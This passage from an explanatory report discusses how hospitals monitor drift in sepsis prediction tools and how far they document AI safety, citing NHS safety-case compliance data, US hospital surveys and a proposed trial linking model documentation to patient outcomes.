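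Under a rule of thumb from credit scoring, a PSI below 0.1 indicates little change and one above 0.25 indicates a large change. By that rule, Hospital B would have little cause for concern, even though its share of patients over 80 has grown by half. That growth matters a lot if the tool misses more cases in that age group. Hospital B would do better to set its own alarm level for each group in its hazard log.

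A hospital can compute the index without waiting to learn which patients had sepsis. The index can also be used to compare patients at two hospitals. If the datasheet gives the share of Hospital A's patients in each age group, Hospital B can measure how much its own patients differ in age before it buys the tool. This is one of the more practical uses of a datasheet, but it requires the developer to publish the actual shares, not just a phrase like "a representative adult population".

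But the PSI can't detect a change that doesn't affect the patient mix. If a new note template at Hospital B stopped the tool from reading patients' fevers, the patients' ages would stay the same. Ardic and Dinc therefore recommend tracking a few performance measures together, including the ratio of observed to expected cases. If the tool's risk scores imply 40 cases of sepsis in a month and 60 occur, the ratio is 1.5, and the tool is underestimating the risk.

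Small hospitals have too few cases to spot a decline in a tool's sensitivity quickly. Suppose a hospital with ten sepsis cases a month investigates whenever the tool misses four or more. If sensitivity fell from 80 to 60 percent, the hospital would have a 62 percent chance of noticing in any one month. It would also investigate in about 12 percent of the months when sensitivity had not changed. Pooling results from several hospitals would help, provided they all ran the same version of the tool.

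Alerts also change the data that a hospital uses to judge them. In the four-system study, a patient counted as having sepsis only if a doctor had ordered cultures and antibiotics, so an alert that prompted those orders could be more likely to count as correct. An alert may also be recorded as a false alarm if a nurse acts on it and the patient never becomes seriously ill. Dutta and colleagues avoided both problems by hiding the scores from staff. They checked performance every week for five and a half months and found no drift, but that is a short period for a tool that a hospital may keep for years.

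### Missing safety cases in England

Hospitals can only act on documents they have. In *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*, Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues (2025) used freedom of information requests to ask 239 NHS organisations in England how many digital health technologies they used and how many of these had the required safety case reports. DCB0129 requires these reports from manufacturers, and DCB0160 requires them from the organisations deploying the technologies.

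Of the 204 organisations that replied, 178 gave a count of their deployments, totalling 14,747. A product in use at 50 hospitals counts as 50 deployments, because each hospital has to make its own assessment. Only 143 organisations gave a full account of their safety cases, covering 8,536 deployments, and 70.1 percent of those deployments had neither report. The researchers' estimate of more than 10,000 undocumented deployments assumes that the remaining deployments lacked reports at a similar rate.

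In the median organisation, 25.6 percent of deployments had both reports, and the average across organisations was 34.7 percent. The share across all deployments with data was lower, at 17.3 percent, because organisations with many systems had generally documented a smaller share of them. Thirteen organisations said all their systems had both reports. The largest of these had 50 systems, which suggests that a medium-sized trust can comply if it chooses to.

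The study covered all kinds of digital tools and did not separate out AI. Organisations disagreed about what to count, and NHS trusts reported anywhere from three to 1,115 systems. One organisation thought the standards covered only its five core record systems, and others used narrower definitions than the standards do, so the true number of systems without documents could be higher.

A report may be missing because nobody analysed the hazards, because the hospital lost the file, or because the hospital never requested the manufacturer's safety case, which may be a good one. One organisation wrote that it did not ask for the manufacturer's report when buying, because suppliers "should provide this by default", and that it kept no record of whether they had. A missing report therefore does not show that a particular system is dangerous. Oskrochi and colleagues did not judge the quality of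 the reports, so having one does not show that a system is safe either. They mention safety cases that were barely altered templates, or that one organisation had copied from another.

Pavard (2026), in *Cutting Through the Noise on DCB0129/0160 Compliance*, objects to the alarm that followed. Writing for 8fold, a consultancy that helps clients comply with these standards, he calls non-compliance "a data point, not a diagnosis", because nobody has measured its effect on patients. He argues that staff may already know and manage the risks of a system they have used for years, in which case a late safety case would add only paperwork. He adds that hospitals repeat one another's assessments of the same product, which takes clinicians away from patients, and that no published evidence shows that employing more clinical safety officers improves patient outcomes.

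He is right that the study measured paperwork, not harm. His point about older systems is weaker. Oskrochi and colleagues cite faults that went unnoticed or uncorrected for years, including an error in one supplier's version of QRISK2, a heart-disease risk calculator. The error lasted from 2009 to 2016 and affected at least 260,000 people. Years of apparently smooth use are therefore poor evidence of safety, although a safety case might not have caught the error.

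Pavard also suggests that many manufacturers' reports exist but that hospitals don't hold them. That would be reassuring about the manufacturers, but hospitals can't have used reports they never had, for example to find the controls that the manufacturer expected their nurses to carry out. Ben Jeeves, chair of a national council of clinical safety officers, called the findings "alarming but not surprising" in Digital Health News' *More than 70% of NHS DHTs have no clinical safety assurance*. He said hospitals were adding technology faster than they were adding people to assess it.

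### What American hospitals check

American hospitals report checking their AI models more, though the survey data are self-reported. According to ONC, 71 percent of hospitals used predictive AI within their record systems in 2024. Of those, 82 percent had evaluated at least some of their models for accuracy, and 71 percent had evaluated all or most of them, up from 63 percent the year before. Fewer, 57 percent, had evaluated all or most of their models for bias.

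Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, used the same survey but included hospitals whose predictive models ran outside the record system. They counted three local checks: accuracy testing, bias testing, and monitoring after installation. They found that 46.7 percent of hospitals did all three on most or all of their models, while 32.6 percent did none of them on most of their models.

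About half of the hospitals contacted responded to the survey, and one person answered for each. A check could mean anything from a silent trial on thousands of patients to a brief look at a spreadsheet. The survey ended in September 2024, before the federal requirement for source attributes took effect, so it can't show whether hospitals read that information. It does suggest that a substantial minority of hospitals had little except the vendor's account to rely on.

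That minority may matter more as hospitals add tools. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 81 percent of hospitals reported using some form of AI in 2025. Those hospitals used it for an average of more than nine different purposes, and somebody would have to check each one.

In a survey reported by HIT Consultant, 41 percent of hospital leaders said that limited vendor documentation, such as model cards and drift reports, was a barrier to auditing their AI. But 37 percent said that their own hospital's tracking of data inputs and model versions was incomplete. Without complete version records, a hospital might be unable to tell whether even an excellent model card describes the version it is using.

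Hospitals can be slow to respond to unfavourable findings about a model, as the first Epic model shows. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using it, while 95 had the second version. Some may have tested the old model and found that it worked well enough for their patients, and others may have lacked the staff to switch. The Michigan study was a prominent paper in a medical journal, yet it did not end the model's use, and a vendor's model card is likely to attract less attention.

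### Who would read a card

Interviews in European hospitals help explain why a document may go unread. For *Requirements and key factors for the successful implementation of AI*, Goerss, Byskov and colleagues (2026) interviewed 55 people in Denmark, Sweden, Germany and Poland, including doctors, managers, lawyers, IT staff and software developers. Many described the process of buying AI as opaque and hard to reconstruct, even for those involved. Legal, security and data protection staff could each delay a purchase, but often nobody was clearly responsible for the whole process. Hospitals kept clinicians out of early decisions to protect their time, and then found that some products did not suit everyday work.

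The interviewees wanted tools that improved care, saved time and fitted existing routines. One researcher said he would persuade a commercial director with figures on how much time a tool saved and how many more patients he could treat. A standard model card has no field for either figure. The interviews don't show what hospitals would do with a better card, because they were about adopting AI in general and the formal analysis used 16 interviews and group discussions led from one German site. They do suggest that a hospital should name the person who will read the card.

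Patients may look for other things. The 18 heart patients who commented on Yoo and colleagues' prototype labels wanted more detail about the technology, but also cared about outside signs of trust, such as a regulator's approval. The prototypes also showed whether the patient's own clinicians recommended the tool. If patients rely on that recommendation, the label protects them only to the extent that their clinicians have examined the evidence. The study collected opinions on a design and did not test whether a label changed anyone's choice.

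The experiment on strep throat screening came a little closer, because one group of participants saw figures for the model's overall performance. But every group saw some supporting information, so the experiment can't show how people would have decided with the AI's advice alone. It also tested single diagnoses, whereas a hospital mostly needs a card when choosing a tool, setting its threshold or deciding whether to switch it off.

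### A study that could link documents to harm

None of these studies, nor the research on recalls of AI devices, measured whether patients come to less harm where the documents are better.

A simple comparison of hospitals would be hard to interpret. A well-run hospital may keep good safety cases and also have enough nurses, so its patients might do better for reasons unrelated to the documents. Incident reports would make the comparison even harder to interpret, because hospitals that take safety seriously tend to report more of their mistakes.

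A randomised trial could deal with both problems. Researchers might recruit 60 hospitals about to install the same sepsis tool and divide them into three groups. The first would receive the vendor's usual material. The second would receive a card with a vague entry in every field, which would earn a perfect completeness score. The third would receive a card with the exact definition of sepsis, results by age group, known exclusions and a worksheet for calculating false alarms from the hospital's own sepsis rate. Comparing the second and third groups would show whether a card's contents matter or only its existence.

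The researchers would record what each hospital did, such as running a silent test, changing the threshold or postponing the launch. They would then review patients' records in the same way at every hospital, counting missed cases, delays in giving antibiotics, and deaths. If the third group's decisions did not differ from the others', any difference in patients' outcomes would probably have another cause.

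Deaths would be the most important outcome and the hardest to study. To have the usual 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the death rate among sepsis patients from 12 to 11 percent, a trial would need about 16,000 sepsis patients in each of two groups. It would need about 1,250 per group to detect a fall from 30 to 25 percent in the share of patients who receive antibiotics late. Both numbers would be larger in practice because patients at the same hospital tend to have similar outcomes. A trial in sixty hospitals could plausibly show whether better documents lead to faster treatment, but it might take several years to show whether they reduce deaths.
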